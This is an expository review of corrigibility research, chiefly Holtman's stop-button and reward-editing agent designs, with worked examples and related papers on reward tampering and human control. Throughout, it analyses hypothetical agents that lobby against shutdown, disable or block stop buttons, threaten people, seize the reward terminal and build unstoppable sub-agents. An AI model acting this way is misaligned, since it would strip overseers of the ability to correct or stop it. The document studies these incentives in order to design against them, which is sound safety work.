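A second catch is that the interlock agent's own planning diagram has no separate node for the button. The button is part of the state of the world, together with the cars, the steel and the owners, and the state is certainly on a path to value. To apply the test, one has to move the button out of the state into its own node, as in the example above, and then draw everything else that the button affects. The alarm that halts the assembly line, for example, needs an arrow from the button to the line. The interlock agent would disconnect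 the alarm, just as the corrected agent did, because Holtman's design removes only the effect of the press on the agent's ability to act.

He turns the test into a method for creating new designs. The designer draws a planning world that forecasts the learning world, finds every path to value that runs through the thing the agent should ignore, and breaks those paths by deleting or rerouting arrows. This always can be done, since deleting all the utility nodes makes the agent indifferent to everything. But that agent would be useless, so the designer tries to cut as little as possible.

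Holtman regards this *correctness by construction* as better than a proof, because the notation makes it easier to see why the design works. That seems fair for the two-step example, where the arrows are easy to check. But the guarantee covers only the diagram, so finding out whether a real button has other effects on the factory would require examining the factory itself.

### Would a clever agent notice?

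An obvious objection is that the agent is being fooled, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent won't stay fooled. Its goal is to maximise its reward function, and the interlocks will one day prevent it from doing so. It can learn this by reading its own design documents and watching other agents being switched off, and it will then remove the interlocks.

Holtman replies that this treats two agents as one. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and the interlocks don't constrain it there. The agent in the learning world looks up what the planning-world agent would do, checks the mode, and acts accordingly, without maximising the reward function itself. For those who still want to describe it as a maximiser, Holtman offers a second reward function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what its program prescribes and 0 otherwise. The agent already gets the maximum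 score on this function, so removing an interlock could only lower its score.

The second reward function is a joke, but it shows that an agent's safety depends on which calculation it performs, not on whether it can be called "rational". One could write a similar function for an agent that jams its stop button, or for a thermostat, so the existence of such a function is no evidence that the interlock agent is safe.

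Holtman seems to be right on that question. To remove an interlock in order to keep running, the agent would have to compare a future in which the interlock stops it with one in which it doesn't, and no part of this agent makes that comparison. Greater intelligence gives it a more accurate L and a better search for policies, but it uses both to plan for a world where the button doesn't stop it. Holtman grants that an agent could learn to predict its own behaviour, since its records contain every action it has taken, but his designs never use such predictions to build a planning world.

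Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that corrigibility runs counter to consequentialist reasoning, in which an agent judges its actions by their results. Holtman thinks he may agree, depending on how the terms are defined. His agent also judges actions by their results, but he would ask exactly which world those results occur in.

The planning-world agent could still disable the interlocks by accident, because it has no incentive to remove or preserve them. Suppose its reward comes from a sensor that counts cars and sends the count to the agent's computer. If L is accurate enough to include that computer, the agent may be able to increase its reward by forcing large numbers into the place where the count arrives. Holtman notes that the agent would be mostly indifferent to the hardware between the incoming signals and the outgoing commands, and might push it aside to get at the count. The interlock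 software runs on that hardware, so it could stop working too.

The 2019 agent was better in this respect because it had a reason to protect R_S. The interlock agent has no such reason to protect its stop mechanism, and would not give up one car to save it, because the mechanism has no effect in the planning world. Its builders have to protect the computer by other means.

The reply also doesn't extend to machines that the agent builds. An interlock agent builds a sub-agent to raise its own score in the planning world, and fitting the sub-agent with a stop button would use resources without raising that score. The power ceiling gives partial protection, because the expected utility it limits includes whatever the sub-agent is going to achieve. If expected utility exceeds the ceiling early enough, the main agent stops before it finishes building the sub-agent. If that happens after the sub-agent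 has started work, only the main agent stops. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping sub-agents unsolved.

The reply also applies only to a machine that was built with a separate planning world and still works as designed. A machine that merely behaved like an interlock agent during training might be doing a quite different calculation inside.

### Why not hide the button?

*Counterfactual Planning* (Holtman, 2021), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, presented the designs to a wider audience. A reader asked how the interlock agent differs from one that hasn't been told about its off switch. In the factory, the two start out alike. An agent that doesn't know about the switch expects 200 if it builds ten cars and 198 if it wastes one on lobbying.

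Holtman answers that it is hard to hide the button from a reasonably curious agent, so what matters is how the agent acts once it finds out. When the agent with the hidden switch learns that a press will end its production after this step, its figures change to 20 without lobbying and 36 if it lobbies for one step's delay, so it starts to lobby. The interlock agent has known about the button all along, and Holtman expects its learned model to include the button and predict presses reasonably well. Its figures remain 200 without lobbying and 198 with it.

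The same reader raised a harder problem. It may not be possible to find and delete whatever represents "I get turned off" in a learned model, because the model might represent that idea in several unconnected ways or work it out again after the deletion. Holtman avoids this by having people write the model's large-scale structure, in which every state leads to a decision and every decision leads to the next state. The agent learns only L, which predicts how its surroundings respond to an action. The part people write determines whether the agent can still act after the stop button is pressed, so nobody needs to find and delete anything inside L.

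This works only if L's predictions are accurate. If L wrongly predicted that pressing the button would blow up the factory, the agent would have a strong incentive to stop people from pressing it. L also has to predict what happens when the agent builds cars while the button is pressed, which the real agent never does.

### Putting the counterfactual in people's wishes

A later proposal from the same online community makes a different thing counterfactual. Holtman's agent plans as if a press had no effect on it. The proposed agent plans as if it had no effect on whether people *want* to press. Its utility is the sum of two parts:

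- how well it shuts down, in a world where somebody wants to press the button
- how well it pursues its normal goal, in a world where nobody does

The designer sets people's wishes by hand in each of the two worlds, and the agent needs a single policy that does well in both. In an example, a prompt shutdown might score 100, and locking the button away would reduce output by one car.

| Policy | Somebody wants to press | Nobody wants to press | Total |
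|---|---|---|---|
| leave the button within reach | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| lock the button away | 0 | 198 | 198 |

The agent leaves the button within reach. It also has no reason to charm or frighten people, because their wishes are fixed in both worlds. Unlike the interlock agent, it has a positive reason to keep the button working, since it would lose 100 if the button broke.

The designer thought that this made the agent better at actively helping people to stop it, but he also listed drawbacks. The agent might build an intrusive system to watch people for signs that they want to press the stop button. It could also gain both parts of its utility by shutting down promptly and arranging to be restarted, a loophole much like creating a sub-agent without a stop button.

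Other readers looked for ways the agent could find out which of the two worlds it was in. It might behave alarmingly and watch how people reacted. If they showed no wish to stop it even then, it could conclude that nobody ever would, and that it no longer needed the button. The author answered that people in the first world might start wanting to press the button at any later time, so a calm reaction today proves little. This helps, but the underlying difficulty remains that real people's wishes depend on what the agent does. An intelligent agent will see evidence of this every day, yet the design relies on it planning as if their wishes didn't depend on its actions.

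The interlock agent also relies on a falsehood, but one about itself. Somebody could win money from the proposed agent by betting that people will want to stop it as soon as it does something frightening. The interlock agent would get those odds right, because its planning world contains people who react as real people do. But it would lose money on a contract to deliver petrol cars the week after the stop button is pressed. If the price were good, it would sign despite a heavy penalty for failing to deliver, because in its planning world pressing the button has no effect on its production of cars.

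## Changing the reward function while the agent runs

A stop button lets people choose between two goals that the designers know before they start the agent. Often people would rather keep the agent running and correct its goal. This is harder to make safe because nobody can store the new reward function in the agent beforehand. If people already knew what it should be, they would have used it from the start. The 2019 agent could calculate V_S because it had R_S from the first step. An agent with an editable goal doesn't have the new function in advance, and it may try to influence which function people choose as well as when they send it.

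Holtman expects people to edit the reward function many times, since they are unlikely to get a complicated one right on the first try. In his example, the owners of an agent want it to make people happy but can't define happiness, so they reward it for the number of people smiling. When the agent exploits this, they send a new function that counts only smiling people who are not on drugs that make them smile. The method works only if people notice each loophole and survive it, and Holtman concedes that they may not always survive.

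### The input terminal

People send their edits through an *input terminal*, a device connected to the agent's computer. It continuously transmits the last uploaded reward function, so the agent receives a complete function in every step, even if nothing has changed. People don't have to write the function as code. Holtman imagines a terminal that accepts spoken instructions, such as an order for coffee or a ban on driving over the cat. The terminal can also have a stop button that sends a function prepared earlier for emergencies, which makes stopping the agent one kind of edit. The terminal replaces only the reward function, while the discount factor and the agent's program stay the same.

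To draw this arrangement, Holtman splits the state of the world into two nodes, one for the digital signal that reaches the agent's computer and one for everything else, including the physical terminal and the people who use it.

### Ten paperclips or a huge number

The simplest design scores each step with the reward function that the terminal is sending in that step. In the planning world, an arrow therefore runs from each step's signal to that step's reward. This design lets people change the agent's rewards as soon as they upload a new function, but it also gives the agent a reason to control the future signal.

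Holtman shows this with an agent that has only two actions. The terminal is sending a function that awards one point for each new paperclip. The agent can make ten paperclips, which has no effect on the terminal. Or it can spend the step entering a function of its own, which awards 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points (a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros) whatever happens in the world. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two steps add up as follows:

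| Action now | This step | Next step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| make ten paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 19 |
| enter the new function | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.9 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

The agent enters the new function at the terminal. Guards there would make little difference. With only a 1% chance of winning a fight for the terminal, the agent would still gain an expected 9 × 10⁹⁹⁹⁷ points by fighting, and even a chance of one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁰ would make fighting worthwhile. An agent with so much to gain would look for loopholes in any penalty for manipulating people, so Holtman, like Soares and colleagues, doesn't rely on such penalties.

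Capping the rewards would reduce the agent's incentive to change its reward function but not remove it. Suppose no function could award more than 20 points a step. Over three steps, the agent would get 27.1 points for making paperclips throughout, and 0 + 18 + 16.2 = 34.2 for spending the first step entering a function that always awards 20.

### Scoring the whole plan with today's function

Holtman fixes this by changing the planning world, leaving the terminal as it is. He redraws the arrows that lead from later signals to later rewards so that they all start from the current signal. The agent then uses the paperclip function to score every step of the plan, whatever the terminal sends later.

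| Action now | This step | Next step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| make ten paperclips | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| enter the new function | 0 | 10 | 9 |

In the second row, the terminal in the planning world sends the new function in the next step, but that function no longer determines any reward. The agent therefore expects to make ten paperclips in that step and get 10 points for them. If it took over the terminal, it would make ten fewer paperclips now without gaining anything later.

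Holtman also deletes the arrows from the signals to the agent's decisions. Otherwise an action could affect a later signal, the signal could affect a later decision, and that decision could affect a reward, which would put the signal back on a path from the action to a reward. With both changes, the agent passes the graphical test for indifference to every later signal. A designer can also leave the later signals out of the diagram, and then the agent doesn't have to predict them.

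The real terminal still works because the agent builds a new planning world in every step and reads the signal again. For example, people could replace the paperclip function with one for staples at the end of step 3.

| Step | Signal from the terminal | Function that scores the whole plan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | paperclips | paperclips | makes paperclips |
| 3 | paperclips, replaced at the end | paperclips | makes paperclips |
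| 4 | staples | staples | makes staples |
| 5 | staples | staples | makes staples |

The agent's goal changes only between rounds of planning. In step 3, the agent plans to make paperclips from step 4 onward, and it drops this plan as soon as the staple function arrives. It does nothing in step 3 to delay the edit, but like the 2019 agent, it also does nothing to prepare for it, such as ordering wire of the right thickness for staples.

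The agent is just as passive if people make a mistake. In one version of the car factory example, Holtman imagines that people switch to electric cars because of global warming, then change their minds and upload the reward function for petrol cars again. The agent goes back to building petrol cars, because Holtman designed it to leave people in control even when they make bad decisions.

### The same behaviour from a correction term

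Holtman designed an agent with an input terminal in 2020, before he stopped using correction terms. He calls its full reward function the *container* and the function that people upload the *payload*. The container stays the same throughout the agent's life and refers to whatever payload the terminal is sending. The agent's tendency to preserve its goal therefore protects the container, while people can still replace the payload.

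The terminal in this design sends both the current payload, R_new, and the payload from one step earlier, R_old. The container's reward for moving from state x to state y is

R_new(x, y) + V_old(x) − V_new(x)

Here V_old(x) is the value for an agent that pursues R_old forever, and V_new(x) is the value for one that pursues R_new forever. In most steps the two payloads are the same function, so the values cancel. In the first step after an edit, they leave what Holtman calls a *balancing term*. This is the 2019 correction term with R_old in place of R_N and R_new in place of R_S, except that R_old and R_new can each be any function that people might upload.

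The term also removes the incentive to enter the huge number. If the paperclip factory never closes, ten paperclips a step are worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points a step are worth 10¹⁰⁰⁰¹. If the agent enters its own function, which gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points a step, the correction in the next step is 100 − 10¹⁰⁰⁰¹ and the rewards from then on add 10¹⁰⁰⁰¹, which leaves 100. Entering the function is worth 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, while making paperclips is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.

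This subtraction has to be exact, which would be difficult on an ordinary computer because a standard floating-point number can't store values much above 10³⁰⁸. The agent with the rerouted arrows avoids the problem because it never calculates what a future reward function would be worth to it.

### The proofs for the 2020 agent

Holtman proves that the 2020 agent always takes the same action as an agent whose permanent reward function is the current payload. The proof requires that the terminal report the previous payload correctly, that the discount factor be below 1, and that the rewards be bounded. A payload can therefore award 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points, but not infinitely many.

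The proof extends the cancellation from 2019. It shows that the agent's value in any state x is V_old(x), the value under the payload from one step earlier. Assume that this holds for the state y that comes next. By then, today's R_new will be the payload from one step earlier, so the value of y is V_new(y). The correction at x is the same for every action, so the agent picks the action with the highest

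Σᵧ p(x, a, y) · ( R_new(x, y) + γ V_new(y) )

An agent with R_new as its permanent reward function maximises the same expression, so both agents choose the same action. The maximum of this expression is V_new(x). Adding the correction V_old(x) − V_new(x) gives V_old(x), so the assumption also holds for x.

The proof can start at the end of a run and work backwards, as the 2019 proof does. When Holtman extends the result to endless runs, he writes V_new where the argument gives V_old, but the result still follows with V_old. In a finite run, the correction must count only the steps that remain. If people replace a function worth 20 a step with one worth 10 when one step is left, the right correction is 10. An agent that always looked two steps ahead would instead receive a correction of 38 − 19 = 19, so it would gain 9 from the edit and have a reason to bring it about.

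Holtman also proves that the agent takes the same action in two worlds that differ only in how the terminal's future signals come about. For example, people in one world might choose the new payloads after careful debate, while in the other somebody picks them by tossing a coin. By the equality just proved, the agent acts as if its current payload were permanent. An agent with a permanent goal gets its rewards from things like paperclips, which are equally likely in both worlds.

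This second proof needs a further condition, similar to C3, that the signals inside the agent's computer can affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A device that reads the payload in the computer would break this condition, but one that reads the physical terminal would not, because the terminal is part of the rest of the world.

The agent's indifference also means it has no reason to stop an intruder from uploading a new reward function, so people have to guard the terminal themselves.

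Holtman gives a learning agent one predictor for the signal and another for everything else, and the second doesn't take the signal as an input. The condition then holds inside the agent's own model, so the agent is indifferent to control of the terminal from the moment it starts running, however little it has learned. He doesn't prove that the agent will eventually act like an optimal one in the real world, although he sees no fundamental obstacle to such a proof.

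He also states, without proof, that replacing the signal predictor with a rule that the signal never changes would not affect the agent's behaviour. This seems right and follows from the proof about control, because the rule is just another way of producing the future signals.

An agent that uses this rule is very similar to the one with the rerouted arrows. In 2021, Holtman said that his two designs behave identically, again without giving a proof. Most of the argument comes from the 2020 equality. Both agents look for the best action under the current reward function, assuming that it will never change, so they will act the same way if they use the same learned model and break ties identically.

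The 2021 diagram directly shows the narrower point that no later signal is on a path to value. This is still more than a diagram could show for the earlier design, since Holtman's diagram of the 2020 agent fitted an agent without the correction term equally well.

### Agents that expect their goals to change

Other researchers reached a similar design while looking for ways to stop agents from tampering with their rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls this design *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts future outcomes and scores them all with its current reward function. The paper traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for *Gödel machines*, programs that can change any part of their own code.

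An agent that scores the future with today's reward function may still not accept edits, depending on how it predicts its own later actions. An agent with an editable goal can undo its own work, for instance by pushing rocks into a goal area and later pushing them out to make room for diamonds. This is called *time-inconsistency*, or TI. A *TI-considering* agent, which Everitt and colleagues had called realistic, predicts that after an edit it will pursue the new goal. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will keep choosing actions by today's function.

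In the paperclip factory example, suppose people are about to send the staple function, which awards one point for each staple and nothing for paperclips. In each step, the agent can make ten paperclips, make ten staples, or make nine paperclips and unplug the terminal, which leaves the paperclip function in force. The totals again cover two steps.

| Agent | Makes ten paperclips | Makes nine and unplugs the terminal | Enters the huge function |
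|---|---|---|---|
| scores each step with that step's function | 10 + 9 = 19 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0.9 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| TI-considering | 10 + 0 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 | at most 9 |
| TI-ignoring | 10 + 9 = 19 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

The TI-considering agent gains nothing from the huge function, because today's function gives no points for it. But it unplugs the terminal because it foresees that the edit would lead it to make staples, which today's function doesn't reward either. The TI-ignoring agent makes its ten paperclips and leaves the terminal alone, like the agent with the rerouted arrows.

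In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks, and visiting the user's square corrects it. An agent that maximises the reward it receives changes the stored settings so that both rocks and diamonds score points, and collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. The TI-ignoring agent receives the correction partly because the user stands right beside its starting square. It would not go out of its way to find a user who was further away.

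These conclusions come from diagrams of optimal agents, and the paper leaves tests on trained agents to later work. They also require that, for both kinds of agent, the stored function does not affect the world directly. If other agents could read it, an agent might edit its function to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score only states of the world, and not which reward function the agent will have later. For the TI-considering agent, changes to the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke an edit to learn something from the user's reaction.

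Neither kind of agent is better for every purpose. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental changes, but also from changes by the user. A TI-ignoring agent lets the user change the function but has no reason to prevent accidental changes. It can also be simpler to build, since it doesn't have to predict future reward functions or how it would act on them.

Some designs let an agent plan for a change in its goal without resisting it. A *direct learning* agent assumes there is one correct reward function, which it doesn't know, and treats messages from people as evidence about it. In this sense, the agent's goal stays the same while its estimate of the goal changes. In the gridworld, if it knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes straight to the user to find out what to gather. An agent that is unsure what people will want may also be more careful about side effects,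 because it needs to remain able to achieve several possible goals.

Such an agent has an incentive to get more informative messages, and might interrogate people by force to get them. It will also disregard a correction it judges uninformative. This is sensible if the person is mistaken, but dangerous if the designers gave the agent a wrong model of how people's messages relate to what they want.

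A *counterfactual reward function* avoids the need for such a model. The designers choose a harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts which reward function people would have installed if it had followed that policy, and pursues that function in the real world. It gains nothing by manipulating people, because manipulation doesn't change what they would have installed under the harmless policy. But the agent may ignore a real edit if people would not have made it under that policy, for example because they are reacting to something that only the real agent did.

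The paper therefore suggests combining such learning with TI-ignoring planning. The agent would plan for new information about its goal but ignore the possibility of people changing how it learns, so it would have no reason to resist such a change. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the learning rule with one that always returns the currently installed reward function, and the agent would then be an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

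## Incentives that indifference leaves in place

Until people press the button, the corrected agent acts like an R_N agent, including in how it treats the button. Holtman distinguishes two kinds of incentive to control the button. A *direct incentive* comes from how a press would affect the agent's own rewards or its ability to act. An *indirect incentive* comes from any other use the agent has for controlling the button. Indifference removes only the direct incentive.

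### Interfering for a tenth of a car

In one of Holtman's simulations of the car factory, the agent can also press the button or permanently disable it in step 3, while still building petrol cars during that step. Holtman multiplied the step's output by a factor between 0.98 and 1.02 whenever the agent did either. The agent loses a tenth of a car by interfering when the factor is 0.99 and gains a tenth when it is 1.01.

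| Output factor | What the simulated agent does | Leaves the button alone | Presses or disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | leaves the button alone | 20 + 180 = 200 | 19.8 + 180 = 199.8 |
| 1.00 | any of the three | 20 + 180 = 200 | 20 + 180 = 200 |
| 1.01 | presses or disables it | 20 + 180 = 200 | 20.2 + 180 = 200.2 |

At 1.01, the agent may press the button three steps before people meant to, or it may prevent them from ever pressing it. Each action gives the agent the same extra 0.2 points, although the outcomes for the people are opposite.

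The correction term still makes interference much easier to prevent, because even a small loss of points deters an agent that has nothing else to gain from interfering. Without the term, the agent would gain about 57 points by disabling the button in step 3 of the 25-step factory, so it would give up that whole step's production to do so.

Holtman therefore wants designers to make sure that interfering always uses up resources the agent could have spent on cars. In his example, people run a remote operations centre that repeatedly sends the agent's computer permission to keep using R_N. The centre signs each message with a secret cryptographic key, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre to steal the key, and either would take a lot of resources.

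This design mainly protects against the agent disabling the button, which Holtman considers more dangerous than an unwanted press. Causing a press could still be easy, since anything that blocks the messages would cause one. If the agent could use the receiving aerial for parts, for example, it would have a reason to take the aerial down.

The 2021 agent is indifferent to the signal from its input terminal, but it may still have an incentive to take the terminal apart for metal and spare parts. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of scrap and spares closer by. This works only if the agent's learned model includes the nearer supply, so he wants such measures to be easy for the agent to recognise.

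### Blocking the button to coerce people

Designers can make interfering harder, but what the agent gains from it depends on R_N and on how people behave. In Holtman's example, an agent whose reward function counts paperclips may consider threatening to kill everybody unless they help it make more. It may also predict that people are more likely to give in if they can't reach the stop button, so its plan would start with blocking the button.

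This can happen even to the interlock agent, which plans in a world where pressing the button doesn't stop it. The people modeled in that world still believe the button works, so they may run for it instead of giving in to the threat. The threat is therefore more effective if the agent blocks their way first.

Suppose forced labour would double petrol production in the factory that never closes, raising the value of the agent's future from 200 to 400 points. People give in with probability 0.3 if they can reach the button and 0.8 if they can't. Leaving aside the time the plan takes, blocking the button therefore raises the agent's expected score by 0.5 × 200 = 100 points, so a lock won't deter the agent if getting past it means building only a few fewer cars.

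Holtman advises overseers to watch for this move and press the button first. If the agent predicts that they will always press it in time, it has no reason to attempt the move. If the agent expects a good chance of blocking the button first, the outcome depends on the power ceiling. In the example, blocking the button and then making the threat gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 200 = 360. A ceiling of 300 would stop the agent before its first move, but a ceiling of 400 would not, and Holtman accepts that the agent would then be unsafe.

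### Equipment needed only after the press

The corrected agent also has no reason to look after equipment that it will need only after the press. In another simulation, the equipment for building electric cars will fail in step 10 unless the agent gives up one car in step 3 to prevent this. The uncorrected agent does so because it foresees needing the equipment. The corrected agent does not, so it builds electric cars for three steps after the press and then has nothing left to do. By letting the equipment fail, it saves 2 points and loses about 39 over 25 steps, discounted to step 3.

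Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement to the five from Soares and colleagues. The agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for a minimally successful shutdown.

To meet this requirement, he adds a penalty to R_N that takes 10,000 points from the agent in any step that begins in a state x where V_S(x) is below 5. With this penalty, the simulated agent gave up the car and kept its electric line. The penalty also applies in the imagined future that V_N(x) describes, so it doesn't depend on when the button is pressed and gives the agent no reason to lobby. The proof still holds, but it now compares the corrected agent with one that pursues the revised R_N.

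The penalty depends on V_S being a good measure of a successful shutdown. The designers must write R_S and choose a threshold in advance, and the agent must be able to calculate V_S(x) for the states it considers. The penalty doesn't protect equipment that R_S doesn't depend on. It gives even the electric line only a little protection. Wrecking half of the line lowers V_S from 100 to 50, which is far above the threshold of 5, so the agent would not give up even one car to prevent it.

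An input terminal makes the problem harder, since nobody knows which goal the agent will have next. Holtman warns that such an agent may over-specialise and take apart any equipment its current goal doesn't require. He suggests listing a varied set of reward functions people might want later, and penalising the agent for losing the ability to pursue them. For example, an agent running a car factory might have to keep it convertible to paperclip production. People can revise the list because it is part of the function they upload, but it protects only the options somebody has thought of.

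### Sub-agents without a stop signal

The agent shows the same neglect towards the machines it builds. Suppose it can stop production for one step to build a second assembly line, which makes only petrol cars and is run by a sub-agent. It can build a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it, and either option stops production for just one step.

In the factory that never closes, the two lines together earn 40 points a step under R_N, so V_N is 400 when the button is pressed. After the button press, the main line builds electric cars. A stoppable second line builds petrol cars for one more step, because the signal takes a step to arrive. An unstoppable second line keeps building petrol cars forever and loses 20 points a step under R_S.

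| Second line | Future scored by R_S | Correction | Total at the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| stoppable | 80 | 400 − 80 = 320 | 400 |
| unstoppable | −100 | 400 + 100 = 500 | 400 |

The corrected agent is indifferent between the two lines, both here and in Holtman's simulation. In this case, adding the penalty for a low V_S makes the agent build the stoppable line, because an unstoppable line lowers V_S to −100, which is below the threshold.

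Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the correction. Its total at the press is then 0.9 × V_N + 0.1 × V_S, or 368 with the stoppable line and 350 with the unstoppable one, so it builds the stoppable line. But a press now lowers its expected total by 32 points, from 400 to 368. In the simulation, the agent lobbied in two steps and delayed the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 8. Because the reduced correction makes the agent's total depend slightly on what happens after the press, the total also depends slightly on when the press comes.

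Neither repair works for a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so a sub-agent that keeps making engines after someone presses the stop button doesn't lower V_S. None of the agents Holtman simulated would have a reason to give this sub-agent a stop function.

One remedy Holtman considers is for society to make sure that components with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest on the market. Another is to penalise the agent for every sub-agent that it cannot stop, but designers would have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" without leaving loopholes. Holtman illustrates the difficulty with a hobby club that the agent founds and subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. After someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from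 starting another one with their own money. He suggests property rights as a starting point for drawing the line.

Holtman's main hope is that capable agents will prefer stoppable sub-agents anyway. An agent that isn't sure which sub-goals it will pursue next week does better with machines it can redirect. His conclusion that his agent meets requirement 4 depends partly on this incentive being strong enough, which he expects but does not prove.

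The expectation is reasonable for an agent working alone in an unpredictable world. But being able to stop the engine plant doesn't give the agent a reason to do so when people press the button, because stopping it doesn't increase R_S. In his follow-up paper, Holtman cites game-theoretic arguments that building an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move against a competitor. A rival cannot profit by threatening the main agent if the main agent has no way to stop its sub-agent.

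People who can edit the reward function are in a better position because they don't need to have defined "sub-agent" in advance. Once they discover the engine plant, they can upload a function that refers to it directly and rewards the agent for closing it. This works only if they discover the plant while the agent can still stop it.

An agent might also replace itself with a version that has no button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* treats this as another way of avoiding shutdown. In its example, a machine learns what a person wants partly from their instructions, but there is a 10% chance that a sign error has corrupted its reward function. In half of those cases, the person will lose 50 points unless the machine shuts down when told to. As compensation for shutting down, the machine receives whatever it would have expected to earn from the point where the person can give the order.

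If avoiding that point slightly lowers the machine's utility, the machine doesn't avoid it, and the person can achieve an expected result of 0.9. If avoiding it slightly raises the machine's utility, the machine goes round the button, and the person's expected result is negative whatever instructions they give. The paper points out that going round the button could also represent removing the actuators that carry out the shutdown. A trivial gain would therefore be enough for the machine to make itself unable to shut down.

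Carey calls this a very naive version of indifference, but Holtman's agent changes its behaviour in the same way between output factors of 0.99 and 1.01. It does better only if the modification is an edit to R_S, because it then loses points by accepting a harmful edit.

Carey also considers basing the compensation on what the machine would earn by avoiding shutdown, so that it never gains by bypassing the button. But a machine that is always exactly indifferent has no preferred action, so its choice is undefined. If the person breaks the tie, the machine has to defer to them whenever it can affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of letting it act on its own.

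### Lobbying because of an attack that never happens

In 2020 Holtman found a world in which his agent with an input terminal lobbies, even though the proofs about the agent still hold. The agent starts with the petrol function, and people upload the electric one at the end of step 6 unless the agent lobbies for a delay. Unlike in the earlier setup, people react if the upload has no effect. If the agent keeps building petrol cars for three more steps, they conclude that something is broken and attack the factory, permanently disabling the petrol line but leaving the electric line intact. The agent can lobby to delay the attack as well as the upload.

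The real agent obeys the upload, so the attack never happens. But the V_old in its balancing term is calculated for an imaginary agent that keeps the petrol function. In that imagined case, people attack the agent because its terminal has no effect.

In the factory that never closes, the imaginary agent earns 54.2 by making petrol cars for three steps. After the attack it can build only electric cars, which add 72.9 under the petrol function. V_old is therefore 127.1 instead of 200, which gives the real agent a reason to delay the upload. The first row below shows its choice one step before the upload. In the second row, the imaginary agent can hold off the attack indefinitely by giving up one car per step.

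| Can lobbying hold off the attack? | V_old at the upload | Builds 10 petrol cars | Builds 9 and delays the upload by a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 127.1 | 20 + 0.9 × 127.1 = 134.4 | 18 + 0.9 × 134.4 = 139.0 |
| yes | 183.8 | 20 + 0.9 × 183.8 = 185.4 | 18 + 0.9 × 185.4 = 184.9 |

In Holtman's simulation, the real agent lobbied at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1.0 or above. As the second row shows, a powerful agent doesn't need to lobby early because it expects to deal with the attack by lobbying after the upload, when the lost cars count for less.

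Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful. But that improvement depends on the agent being able to lobby against the attack. If people could attack without warning, the first row would apply to a powerful agent too, as long as it could still delay the upload.

None of this contradicts the equivalence proof, which shows that the real agent acts like one with a permanent petrol goal. Such an agent would be better off if people uploaded the electric function later. The real agent is still indifferent to the signal that reaches its computer, but not to people's decision to change its goal, because in the imagined future that decision leads to the attack.

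When Holtman revised his 2019 paper, he added a warning that an agent can provably meet all six requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". Requirement 2 literally forbids any incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, so the warning makes sense only if the requirement covers just direct incentives.

Penalising manipulation directly would avoid this problem if designers could measure it. Holtman points out that they can build a sensor that detects a broken vase, and perhaps a camera system that detects a robot holding somebody back from the terminal, but not one that reliably detects manipulation in general. He accepts the limits of indifference mainly because it needs only signals that are easy to provide. He is looking for ways to weaken the remaining incentive, but doubts that anyone can remove it in every real case.

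The 2021 version of the terminal agent plans in a similar imagined world, where uploading a new function has no effect. Holtman considers editing this world if its contents are readable enough. For most of his designs, giving the imagined people stronger weapons would make the agent less willing to start a fight. For the terminal agent it might be dangerous because, as the attack on the factory shows, the better people are at attacking an agent that ignores its terminal, the more the agent expects to lose once they upload a new function. Removing some of people's real weapons from the planning world works better for this agent, which would then underestimate its opponents in a fight. Holtman suggests thinking of the stop button itself as a weapon that the agent cannot see.

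### What a stop button needs from people

A stop button protects people only if they press it when they should. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore defines safety by how the agent and the person behave together, not by the agent's incentives.

The informal definition of corrigibility from Soares and colleagues requires more than a lack of resistance. A corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. When it modifies itself or builds new systems, it preserves people's ability to correct it.

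In their formal model, the agent acts, a person may ask it to shut down, and the agent acts again. The agent counts as shut down only if all its sub-agents are too. The person has a utility function of their own, with zero as a neutral level. The agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if somebody intervenes to set the person's request to "shut down", the agent is certain to shut down.
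- **Vigilance:** the agent's behaviour ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would be better off on average if the agent stopped.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero.

The average in the second condition depends on how the agent actually behaves. If the agent hides bad news, the person can learn nothing from its absence, and a vigilant person has to act accordingly. The third condition rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that stopping it would be too harmful.

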